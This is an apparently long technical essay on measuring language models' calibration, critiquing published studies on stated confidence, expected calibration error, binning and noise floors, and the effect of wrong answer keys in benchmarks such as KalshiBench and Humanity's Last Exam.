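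Nobody seems to have published a reply to this specific model. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, a study of how people predict their own learning, criticizes the repeated return of statistical accounts of the effect, although researchers have "repeatedly debunked" them as exhaustive explanations. Limits do explain part of the effect, but only a few points. The Psychologist describes a survey of 1,300 Americans in which about a third claimed to know as much about the causes of autism as doctors and scientists do, and this group knew the least. Their error spans most of the scale, so a limit at the bottom can't account for it.

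### Accuracy below chance

On a multiple-choice test, a model's confidence in its answer should never be below the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% on a yes/no question. If a model assigns its chosen option a 10% chance of being correct on a four-option question, another option must be more likely, and the model should choose that one. When accuracy falls below the guessing rate, even sensible confidence reports will look overconfident, by at least the gap between the guessing rate and the accuracy.

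On a short test, a model can score below the chance floor through bad luck and look overconfident. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions and states 25% confidence each time will score 20% or less about 15% of the time. Over many tests, good and bad luck balance out. But if researchers use the probability of the chosen option as the confidence, the error is always toward overconfidence. A model that knows nothing may still give the four options probabilities of 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. If it chooses the most probable option, its confidence is 31%, but its expected accuracy is still 25%.

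Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered this floor in *Beyond the Final Layer*, which measured calibration in more than 100 languages. They gave eight small and medium-sized models four-option exam questions and compared the results in English with those in 14 other languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got 23.1% of the Chinese questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues recommend ignoring calibration measures for any language in which a model scores at or below chance.

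The Chinese result shows why that is good advice. Mean confidence was 23.2%, so the overconfidence gap was almost zero, yet the published ECE was 41.9 points, the worst of any language for that model. Neither figure looks right. Under the method the paper describes, confidence is the largest of four probabilities that add up to 100%, so it can't average less than 25%. The researchers may have used the raw probability of the answer's letter, which can average less than 25% because tokens other than the four letters also get some of the probability. ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as zero. Mean confidence was 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones, so that distance is only 36 points.

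Some other results are so far below chance that ignorance can't explain them. Mistral 7B scored 0.1% in Bengali and 1.6% in Hindi. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so Mistral's most likely next token was probably often not one of the four letters. Even 25% confidence, which is appropriate for a random guess, would look about 25 points too high on the Bengali questions, whatever the model knew about Bengali or about itself.

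These cases affect one of the study's main comparisons. Mistral's average ECE was 23.9 points in English and 34.2 in the other languages, a difference of 10.3. But Mistral scored below 25% in seven of the 14 other languages. If we follow the researchers' own advice and leave those seven out, the average for the rest is 25.8 and the difference shrinks to 1.8 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, only Chinese was below chance, and leaving it out reduces the difference from 18.5 points to 17.1. The finding that calibration is worse outside English therefore holds for Llama but nearly disappears for Mistral. (In Llama's case it isn't a finding of overconfidence, since the model's average confidence outside English was about 7 points below its accuracy.)

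### Ninety, ninety-five, a hundred

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the choice of scale affects the confidence that language models report. They gave six models 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports.

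Rounding alone would have little effect on measured overconfidence. Rounding a whole-number percentage to the nearest multiple of five moves it by at most two points, and the movements up and down largely cancel. Rounding can't explain the 21-point shortfall for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave 100% confidence for 68% of its answers but got only 79% of those right.

Restricting confidence to a few numbers can have a larger effect. If a model reports only 90, 95 or 100, its mean confidence is at least 90%, so it will be overconfident by at least 11 points on any test where it gets 79% right. That miscalibration is real, but the model may still discriminate well between right and wrong answers, because it may use 90 where a calibrated model would use 55. On the standard scale, GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.88, although three numbers made up 85% of its confidence reports.

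Dai and Wang then changed the scale. Some versions had fewer steps (0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50), some a raised lower end (20–100, 40–100 and 60–100), and some odd limits such as 0–73 or 3–38. In every prompt, they explained that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant certainty, and they converted all the reports to a 0–1 range. Their main measure was metacognitive efficiency, where a value of 1 is meant to show that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers.

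| Model | Most common report on 0–100 | Accuracy of those answers | Efficiency on 0–100 | Efficiency on 0–20 | Efficiency on 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 79% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 83% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 76% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 79% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
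| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 71% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, including a seventh, Llama 3 8B, added for this comparison. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came from the confidence reports. The advantage of 0–20 stayed the same size when two of the models sampled words more randomly, and when the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2.

The models adapted poorly when the scale's lower limit was raised. On the 60–100 scale, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3% of the available range. Round numbers remained overrepresented on scales with unusual limits. On the 0–73 scale, 77% of GPT-5.2's reports were multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the available numbers are. On the 3–38 scale, 21% of Qwen3-30B's reports fell clearly outside the limits.

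The efficiency figures should be read with some caution. As defined in the paper, both halves of the ratio come from the same confidence reports. Each half compares how often right and wrong answers get a confidence above some cut-off. The ratio therefore doesn't compare confidence with the information behind the answers, which the study of visual puzzles by McIntosh and colleagues did. The cut-off also falls in different places on different scales, because Dai and Wang applied cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 after converting the reports to a 0–1 scale. A report of 95 on the 0–100 scale becomes 0.95 and passes the lower cut-off, but on the 60–100 scale it becomes (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 and fails. Some of the steep fall on the 60–100 scale may therefore come from the conversion. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, so it would be a better basis for comparing scales.

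The same conversion can change the overconfidence gap. A model that always outputs 95, whatever the scale, has a confidence of 95% on the 0–100 scale and 87.5% on the 60–100 scale. Its gap falls by 7.5 points although the model has not changed.

However, a better scale removes little of the miscalibration. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 reduced ECE by 2 to 4 points in the six main models, and clustering makes ECE less stable. On the standard scale, accuracy was 10 to 29 points below the confidence values the models gave most often. Round numbers are therefore a weak explanation for how overconfident these models are, but a better one for why confidence moves so little when accuracy changes a lot.

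### A steep slope in GPT-4o

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* interprets this kind of pattern as a Dunning–Kruger effect. The researchers generated 10,000 yes/no questions by chaining together facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that models would have to reason and not just remember. Five models answered each question and estimated the probability that they were right. 545 people did the same for ten questions each, drawn from a subset of 2,000, and were paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates.

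| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Standard deviation of confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Slope of accuracy on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 points | 4.5 points | 0.12 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 points | 5.3 points | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 points | 4.4 points | 0.24 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | +23 points | 10.2 points | 0.28 | 1.46 |
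| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | +33 points | 7.5 points | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 points | 20.3 points | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The Dunning–Kruger claim is based on the slopes in the last column. A calibrated model has a slope of 1, meaning that its accuracy falls 10 points when its confidence falls 10 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell about 25 points for each 10-point fall in confidence. On the fitted line, it is right 80% of the time when it states 100%, 67% when it states 95% and 54% when it states 90%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 20 to 36 points as confidence falls. In people, the gap shrinks as confidence falls. The researchers conclude that language models are much less aware than people of the limits of their knowledge, and that more advanced models show a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect.

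Random noise in the confidences can't explain GPT-4o's slope of 2.57. Noise multiplies the slope by the reliability of the confidences, which is below 1, so it always makes the slope flatter. GPT-4o answered the same questions in six runs, and the spread of its confidences in the first two implies a correlation of about 0.78 between them. Correcting for that much noise would raise the slope to about 3.3. Noise could, however, explain the human slope of 0.52. If people's confidence would be perfectly calibrated without noise, and the noise varies about as much as the noise-free confidence, their slope would be close to that value.

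A compressed range of reports directly produces a steep slope. Suppose a model knows its true chance of success, *T*, exactly but states its confidence as *C* = *k* + *bT*, with *b* less than 1. The slope of accuracy on confidence is then 1/*b*, or 2.57 if *b* is 0.39. Such a model would say 90 when its chance of success was 54%, 95 when it was 67% and 100 when it was 80%. It would fit GPT-4o's line perfectly, even though it knew exactly how likely it was to get each question wrong.

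GPT-4o's confidence doesn't track correctness perfectly, but in the table it correlates with correctness slightly better than people's confidence does. The slope is this correlation multiplied by the spread of correctness and divided by the spread of confidence. Since GPT-4o's confidences vary only about a quarter as much as people's, its slope is roughly five times as steep. The effect of spread is even clearer when GPT-4o is compared with Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same accuracy and almost the same correlation. Llama's confidences vary about twice as much as GPT-4o's, and its slope is little more than half as steep.

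The paper contains a further test of this explanation. The researchers also asked each model for the probability that its facts were right and the probability that its reasoning was right, then multiplied the two as a second measure of confidence. In GPT-4o, this product had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, larger than that of the directly reported confidence, but its correlation with correctness was almost the same, at 0.26. The slope fell from 2.57 to 1.54, even though the answers were the same and only the spread of the confidence measure had changed much.

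GPT-4o and o1 have steeper slopes than GPT-3.5 mainly because their confidence better predicts whether they are right. Interpreting the steeper slopes as a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect in more advanced models therefore mistakes an improvement for a flaw. A model whose confidence was unrelated to correctness would have a slope of zero and, by the researchers' reasoning, no Dunning–Kruger effect.

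### The level of overconfidence is a separate matter

None of this removes the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy. A compressed range could sit anywhere on the scale, and the range these models use is far too high. The upper limit can't explain the gaps either, because noise near 100% lowers the mean reported confidence.

The chance floor accounts for part of GPT-3.5's 59-point gap. A sensible confidence report on a yes/no question is at least 50%, so a model that gets 35% right will look overconfident by at least 15 points. The other 44 points have some other cause. GPT-3.5 scored 35% in all six runs, so its below-chance score was not bad luck, and giving the opposite answer every time would have raised it to 65%.

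The choice of questions accounts for some of o1's gap. The researchers checked the 2,000 questions they gave to people by hand, to prevent mistakes caused by ambiguous wording. On those questions, o1's accuracy rose from 73% to 81% and its gap fell from 22 points to 15. GPT-4o's gap fell from 30 points to 26. The human gap on the same questions was 4 points, which may be slightly too large because the researchers left out 43 people who had seldom reported a confidence of 50% or more. Leaving them out raised the average human confidence by one or two points.

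So the finding that these models were much more overconfident than people on the same questions stands, although all five models are now old. Their overconfidence also affected users. In a second experiment, people could revise their answers after seeing one from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Among those who also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so their overconfidence grew from about 6 percentage points to 15. A control group that could revise without help barely changed.

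## Binning and sample size in expected calibration error

Papers that call an AI model badly calibrated usually cite its expected calibration error (ECE). ECE depends on the model, the size of the test, and the bins, which are the groups into which researchers sort the answers by confidence. On a short test, even a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE of more than 10 points. Wide bins can also hide errors, giving a badly calibrated model an ECE near zero.

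### The calculation

The formula is

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − mean confidence|,

where the sum runs over the bins, *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the number on the whole test. The next table applies it to 100 answers.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 60% | −5 points | 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 |
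| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 70% | +5 points | 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 84% | +11 points | 0.50 × 11 = 5.5 |
| All | 100 | 81% | 75% | +6 points | 8.0 |

The two overconfident bins contribute 7 points and the underconfident bin contributes 1. ECE adds these amounts to give 8, while the overconfidence gap subtracts the second from the first to give 6. ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but readers can separate the two parts if a paper reports both figures. The overconfident part is half the sum of ECE and the gap, here (8 + 6) / 2 = 7.

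If all the answers go into one bin, ECE equals the size of the gap.

### The noise floor

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains *n* answers, each with a chance *p* of being right. The bin's accuracy will vary by luck around *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Over many tests, good and bad luck balance out. But ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so good and bad luck both count as error. When deviations follow a normal curve, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Each bin of a perfectly calibrated model therefore has an expected error of about

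0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The noise floor is the average of these errors, weighted by bin size. If the model's confidences are all close to 70% and 100 answers are split into ten bins of ten, the standard deviation of each bin's accuracy is 14.5 points and the floor is about 11 points. With 100 answers in each bin, the floor is less than 4 points. The next table gives the floor for other tests, also with confidences near 70% and bins of equal size.

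| Answers on the test | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 points | 11.2 points | 17.3 points |
| 300 | 4.7 points | 6.6 points | 9.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |

Chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model some expected calibration error, and halving this floor takes four times as many questions. The floor is also lower for models whose confidences are close to 0% or 100%, because chance changes their measured accuracy less. It is less than half as high at 95% confidence as at 70%.

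Subtracting the floor from a published ECE usually overcorrects, because chance inflates small errors far more than large ones. In bins of ten answers near 70%, a true error of 0 points appears as about 11, a true error of 14.5 as about 17, and a true error of 29 as about 29.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of confidences as a real image classifier and tested it a million times on 200 items. With 15 bins, the measured error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. Using a root-mean-square version of ECE, they also estimated that detecting a real error of 2 points takes more than 10,000 answers, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points are reliably detectable.

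A similar simulation estimates the noise floor for any study. The researcher keeps the model's stated confidences, replaces the real grades with random ones (an answer at 80% confidence counts as right with probability 0.8), calculates ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. The average ECE is the noise floor, and the spread shows how far above it a calibrated model's ECE could be by chance.

### Faults that wide bins hide

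Using fewer bins lowers the noise floor, but it can also hide real errors. Merging the first two bins in the table of 100 answers gives one bin from 50% to 80%, which holds 50 answers with a mean confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 66%. ECE falls from 8 points to 6, although the answers and confidences are the same. Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged.

Binning can hide large errors. Suppose a bin from 50% to 100% contains 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 90 are right, and 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE, even though the model's confidence is off by 30 points on each set.

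Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, analysed the two problems together. On average, chance makes ECE too high as an estimate of the error between bins, and that error is itself too low as an estimate of the model's true calibration error. ECE is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true error. They proved that with bins of equal width, the expected distance between the two is at most

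(1 + *L*)/*B* + √(2*B* ln 2 / *N*),

where *B* is the number of bins and *L* is the steepest rate at which accuracy changes with confidence. The first term is the cost of wide bins and the second is the cost of chance. The number of bins that minimises the total grows with the cube root of the test size, so a test with eight times as many questions should have twice as many bins.

The formula is more useful for that rule than for judging a particular result. For a calibrated model (*L* = 1) and 1,000 answers, the best choice is about 23 bins. Even then, the formula guarantees only that the average error in ECE is at most 27 points, and the actual error is normally much smaller.

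### Equal widths, equal sizes and clustered confidences

Researchers usually divide the confidence scale into 10 or 15 bins of equal width. They can instead rank the answers by confidence and put the same number in each bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal counts gave less biased results on all three of their image datasets. The classifiers were highly confident about most images, so with equal-width bins, most of the data fell in the top bin and the lower ones were nearly empty.

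Language models' stated confidences are even more concentrated, because the models mostly use a few round numbers. Dai and Wang compared confidence scales and also checked how much their results depended on the bins. The next table gives ECE for two models on questions from MMLU.

| Model and scale | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 8.2 points | 9.5 points | 10.2 points |
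| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 5.1 points | 5.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–100 | 11.5 points | 13.2 points | 14.5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–20 | 8.2 points | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |

Dai and Wang write that GPT-5.2's ECE on the 0–100 scale changed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but the figures in their table imply changes of 24% for GPT-5.2 and 26% for Llama 4 Maverick. Using 20 bins splits each of the 10 bins in two, so the increase must come from chance and from opposite errors that had canceled out in the wider bins. At every number of bins, though, ECE was lowest on the 0–20 scale, and GPT-5.2 did better than Llama on the same scale.

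Switching from equal-width to equal-size bins made an even larger difference. With ten bins on the 0–100 scale, the switch reduced GPT-5.2's ECE from 8.2 points to 5.1 and Llama's from 11.5 to 7.8. Since ECE can't be smaller than the overconfidence gap, GPT-5.2's gap on these questions was at most 5.1 points.

Equal-size bins also cause problems when many confidences are identical. GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence on about 41% of the MMLU questions. To fill ten equal bins, a program has to split those answers across at least four of them, often in the order they are stored. This adds chance error without revealing anything new about the model. When a model uses so few different confidence values, giving each value its own bin is simpler and prevents errors at different confidences from canceling, although estimates for rarely used values will still be noisy.

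### Correcting for chance

The debiased estimator removes the expected contribution of chance from each bin. Several statisticians published versions of it in 2012, and Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed one for machine learning in 2019. It uses the squared difference between a bin's accuracy and its average confidence because the effect of chance on that square is simple. Chance adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* on average, where *p* is the bin's true accuracy and *n* is its number of predictions. A standard estimate of that amount is *a*(1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1), where *a* is the bin's observed accuracy. The estimator subtracts this from the bin's squared difference, averages the results over the bins and takes the square root.

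Suppose a bin holds ten answers with 70% confidence and five are right. The squared difference is 0.2² = 0.040. Subtracting the correction, 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 = 0.028, leaves 0.012, and the square root gives an estimated error of 11 points instead of 20. If seven are right, the difference is zero and the corrected value is −0.023. Negative values are necessary because they offset the positive values from bins in which a calibrated model was unlucky.

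The debiased estimator can't detect errors that cancel within a bin, and it can't correct a bin that contains only one answer. It also measures root-mean-square calibration error, so its values aren't directly comparable with ordinary ECE.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different method, the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It assumes that a model's accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. The sweep starts with two equal-size bins and increases the number by one until some bin has a lower accuracy than the bin below it, then uses the last number that had no such drop. On a short test, a drop soon occurs by chance, so the sweep uses few bins, which limits the noise.

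In simulations based on ten image classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about a third smaller than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator did better when the model was perfectly calibrated. The sweep assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. If a model is right less often at 100% confidence than at 95%, the sweep stops early, and its wide bins can hide the drop in accuracy.

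Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, doesn't use bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that it takes a weighted average over answers with nearby confidences and automatically chooses how far that average reaches. This avoids large changes when a confidence moves slightly across a bin's edge. But it works best if nearby confidences have similar errors, because opposite errors at neighbouring confidences can still cancel. Smooth ECE also has its own definition, so it need not equal the calibration error that ECE tries to estimate.

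Berta and colleagues' own method, V-ECE, uses separate answers to find a pattern and to measure it, much like the split tests that correct for regression to the mean. It divides the answers into five parts, estimates from four of them how accuracy depends on confidence, and applies only the direction of the estimated error to the fifth. Suppose the estimate from the first four parts is that answers at 90% confidence are right less than 90% of the time, and that in the fifth part 14 of 20 such answers are right. V-ECE then counts 90 − 70 = 20 points of error for those answers. If the estimated accuracy had been above 90%, it would have counted −20. For a calibrated model, the direction estimated from four parts is unrelated to luck in the fifth, so the counted errors average zero.

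V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error because it sometimes gets the direction of a real error wrong. Berta and colleagues tested it on 176 yes/no classifiers with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of it. V-ECE and its variants overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of trials, while most methods that used the same answers to find and measure the pattern overestimated it in 69% to 98%. V-ECE was significantly more accurate than smooth ECE and about as accurate as ordinary ECE with 15 equal-size bins. The test sets had at least 915 items. On a test of 100 or 300 questions, V-ECE would have much less data for learning the direction and would probably miss more of the error. It can also estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

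None of these estimates includes a measure of its uncertainty. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) calculate a confidence interval for the debiased squared error in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*. The estimate varies differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models, so their method treats the two cases separately and includes zero in the interval only if a calibrated model could plausibly have produced the result. They found that the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the test questions, gave intervals that missed the true value too often, especially when the calibration error was small.

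Sun and colleagues applied their method to the stated confidences of four models on 100 MMLU questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, ordinary ECE was 37.3 points for Llama 2 7B, 13.9 for Llama 3 8B, 9.0 for Qwen3 8B and 7.2 for Qwen3 14B. Only Llama 2's error was statistically significant. This is plausible, since even a calibrated model has a noise floor of 7 points when its 100 answers are spread evenly over just five bins near 80% confidence. But the result doesn't show that the other three models were calibrated, because a test with only 100 questions could easily miss a real error of several points.

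The mathematical analysis also assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and that confidences cover the whole scale, so every bin receives more answers as the test grows. If a model's confidences cluster at 90, 95 and 100 percent, the second assumption fails no matter how many questions the model answers.

### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that five leading models were all overconfident about future events. The test, KalshiBench, has 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on such events. Every outcome became known after October 1, 2025, the latest date covered by any model's training data, so no model could have memorised the answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

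The noise floor, calculated from the number of predictions Nel lists for each bin, is 5.8 points for Claude and 3.8 for GPT-5.2. Claude's ECE is about twice its floor, and GPT-5.2's is about ten times. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated model with the same confidences as Claude would reach Claude's ECE of 12 points by chance in well under one test in a thousand. Some outcomes may not be independent, since Nel allowed two questions from the same series. The debiased estimator lowers Claude's root-mean-square error from 14 points to 11.

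The larger ECEs have a more serious problem, which the paper doesn't mention. The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then to give its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It evidently reported its confidence in its own answer, and the scoring treated 90% confidence in "no" as 90% confidence in "yes".

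Two of the paper's tables conflict in a way that supports this explanation. One lists GPT-5.2's "accuracy" as 34% at confidences of 90% or more, but in the other, only 28% of its answers above 90% confidence were wrong. The 34% is the share of events that happened, regardless of what GPT-5.2 predicted.

Nel also reports each model's average confidence. These averages are consistent with the bins only if a number below 50 counts as confidence in "no". They are about the same however a model understood the instruction, so they give a more reliable overconfidence gap.

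| Model | Published ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 points | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.4 points | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.7 points | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 points |
| Kimi K2 | 29.8 points | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 points |
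| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 points | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 points |

DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have misread the instruction on some questions and followed it on others. All four models with high ECEs were still overconfident by 9 to 16 points. With 300 questions, the standard error of accuracy is less than 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

Nel's other conclusions are less secure. GPT-5.2's poor result was the main evidence that extended reasoning harms calibration, but its gap is slightly smaller than Qwen's. Nel also found that only Claude forecast better than someone who always gave the overall frequency of "yes". That comparison uses the same misread numbers, so it may have been unfair to the other four models.

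The direction matters in Claude's case. A calibrated model would have a gap of at least 4.5 points in either direction about one time in 15, so the average is weak evidence of overconfidence, and the bins are more informative. Claude mostly followed the instruction, so its numbers below 50 can be converted into confidence in "no".

| Claude's confidence in its own answer | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
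|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 56 | 95% | 77% | +18 points |
| 80–90% | 48 | 85% | 77% | +8 points |
| 70–80% | 66 | 75% | 62% | +13 points |
| 60–70% | 60 | 64% | 68% | −4 points |
| 50–60% | 70 | 56% | 66% | −9 points |

ECE for these five bins is 10.5 points. About 7.5 points come from overconfidence when Claude was fairly sure, and 3 from underconfidence when it was unsure. Someone who acted only on its most confident forecasts might have expected to be wrong 5% of the time, but would have been wrong 23% of the time.

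### Large errors and small differences

Chance has little effect on the very large calibration errors reported in Humanity's Last Exam. These are root-mean-square errors, so chance adds at most 0.25/*n* to their square, where *n* is the number of answers per bin. Removing that maximum would reduce an error of 50 points to 49.7 with bins of 100 answers and to 47.4 with bins of ten.

Small differences between low ECEs need more caution, even if changing the bins doesn't change the ranking. Ghosh and colleagues compared three confidence measures on the same 842 questions: the models' stated confidence after recalibration, a classifier that uses the models' internal activity, and agreement among repeated answers. Their ECEs were 3.7, 5.0 and 7.0 points, respectively, with 15 bins, and 3.3, 3.4 and 6.8 with ten. The ranking stayed the same, but the classifier's ECE fell by about a third, and the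 gap between it and stated confidence shrank from 1.3 points to 0.1.

The recalibrated stated confidences rarely exceeded 50%, so they occupied about half of the ten bins. With that spread, even a perfectly calibrated measure would have an ECE of 2 to 3 points on 842 questions, which is the noise floor. The ECE of stated confidence was therefore close to the best result the test could show.

Zhou and colleagues describe a fivefold difference in Llama 3's calibration, with an ECE of 4.6 points in English and an average of 23.1 in other languages. Their accuracy figures suggest they used about 1,000 questions per language. With that many questions, the noise floor is around 3 points, so much of the English figure could be chance. This makes the ratio unreliable, but the 18.5-point difference is far too large to be chance.

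Two models with similar ECEs can also need opposite corrections. Outside English, the multilingual model Aya had an average ECE of 26.8 points and was overconfident, while Llama 3 was underconfident. Lowering both models' confidence would improve Aya's calibration but worsen Llama 3's.

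## Wrong answer keys and wrong grades

The overconfidence gap, ECE and AUROC all compare confidence with grades, and some grades are wrong. The answer key may contain a wrong answer, or the grader, whether a program or another model, may fail to recognise a right one. Either way, a correct and confident answer is graded as a confident mistake. Answer-key errors add only a few points of false overconfidence on most tests, but they can add ten points or more on tests made of questions that models have failed.

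### What a wrong key adds to the gap

Suppose a share *e* of a test's keys is wrong, scattered at random among the questions. Let *A* be the model's true accuracy, and *m* the chance that its answer matches the key on a question where the key is wrong. Its measured accuracy is

*S* = (1 − *e*)*A* + *em*,

and its measured gap is

*C* − *S* = (*C* − *A*) + *e*(*A* − *m*),

where *C* is mean stated confidence. The last term is the false overconfidence. If 3% of the keys are wrong, and a model is right 90% of the time and never matches a wrong key, this term is 0.03 × 90 = 2.7 points. It can't be larger than *e*, so a test with 3% wrong keys can't give a calibrated model a gap of 20 points.

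On written-answer questions, *m* is usually close to zero because a model can be wrong in many ways. On a four-option test, a model that picks a wrong option will pick the wrongly keyed one about a third of the time, so *m* is about (1 − *A*)/3. The next table shows the effect of 5% wrong keys on such a test.

| True accuracy | Chance of matching a wrong key | Measured accuracy | False overconfidence |
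|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7% | 90.3% | +4.7 points |
| 70% | 10% | 67.0% | +3.0 points |
| 40% | 20% | 39.0% | +1.0 point |
| 25% | 25% | 25.0% | 0 |

Random errors in the answer key lower the measured accuracy of the best models most and, on average, don't change the score of a model that guesses at random. This makes a comparison of models less likely to show the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the least accurate models are the most overconfident.

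Wrong answer keys can make a model look more overconfident in one subject than in another, because some subjects have more of them. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in two subjects and always states 80% confidence, but 2% of the keys are wrong in one subject and 20% in the other. If the model never matches a wrong key, it scores 78% in the first subject and 64% in the second, so its confidence exceeds its score by 2 points and 16 points. Splitting each subject's questions into two halves would not remove this difference.

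Errors in the answer key also inflate the number of mistakes a model appears to make when it is nearly certain. A calibrated model is wrong on 1% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence. If the key is wrong for 3% of those questions, the measured error rate is about 4%, roughly four times the true rate.

### Wrong keys among a model's failures

A small share of wrong keys in a test can become a large share of the questions a model fails. Suppose 3% of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of questions correctly, whether or not the key is right. About 27 of its correct answers will be marked wrong, alongside about 97 real errors on the correctly keyed questions, so questions with wrong keys will make up over a fifth of its recorded failures.

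| | Questions | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key is right | 970 | 97 |
| Key is wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 127 |

Of the 127 apparent failures, 30 (24%) have a wrong answer key. This share is higher for more accurate models. It would be 6% for a model that is right half the time and 61% for one that is right 98% of the time.

If a test builder keeps only those 127 questions, the model's measured accuracy on them is zero. But it answered 27 of the 30 wrongly keyed questions correctly, so its true accuracy is 21%, and the wrong keys have added 21 points to its gap. Unlike chance mistakes, this error remains on a second run, because the model will give the same correct answers and they will be marked wrong again.

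Humanity's Last Exam was exposed to this problem. Of 70,000 submitted questions, about 13,000 went on to human review because the models' answers did not match the key. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of those reached review, they would make up 27% of the 13,000, and the reviewers would have to find them. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

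### Humanity's Last Exam after correction

FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research, using human reviewers and AI analysis. It estimated that about 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers, The Decoder reports, and released a smaller set it had vetted. The exam's makers, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, describe every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". They also held a public review after releasing the exam to collect corrections.

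A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, then checked all 2,500 questions on the exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

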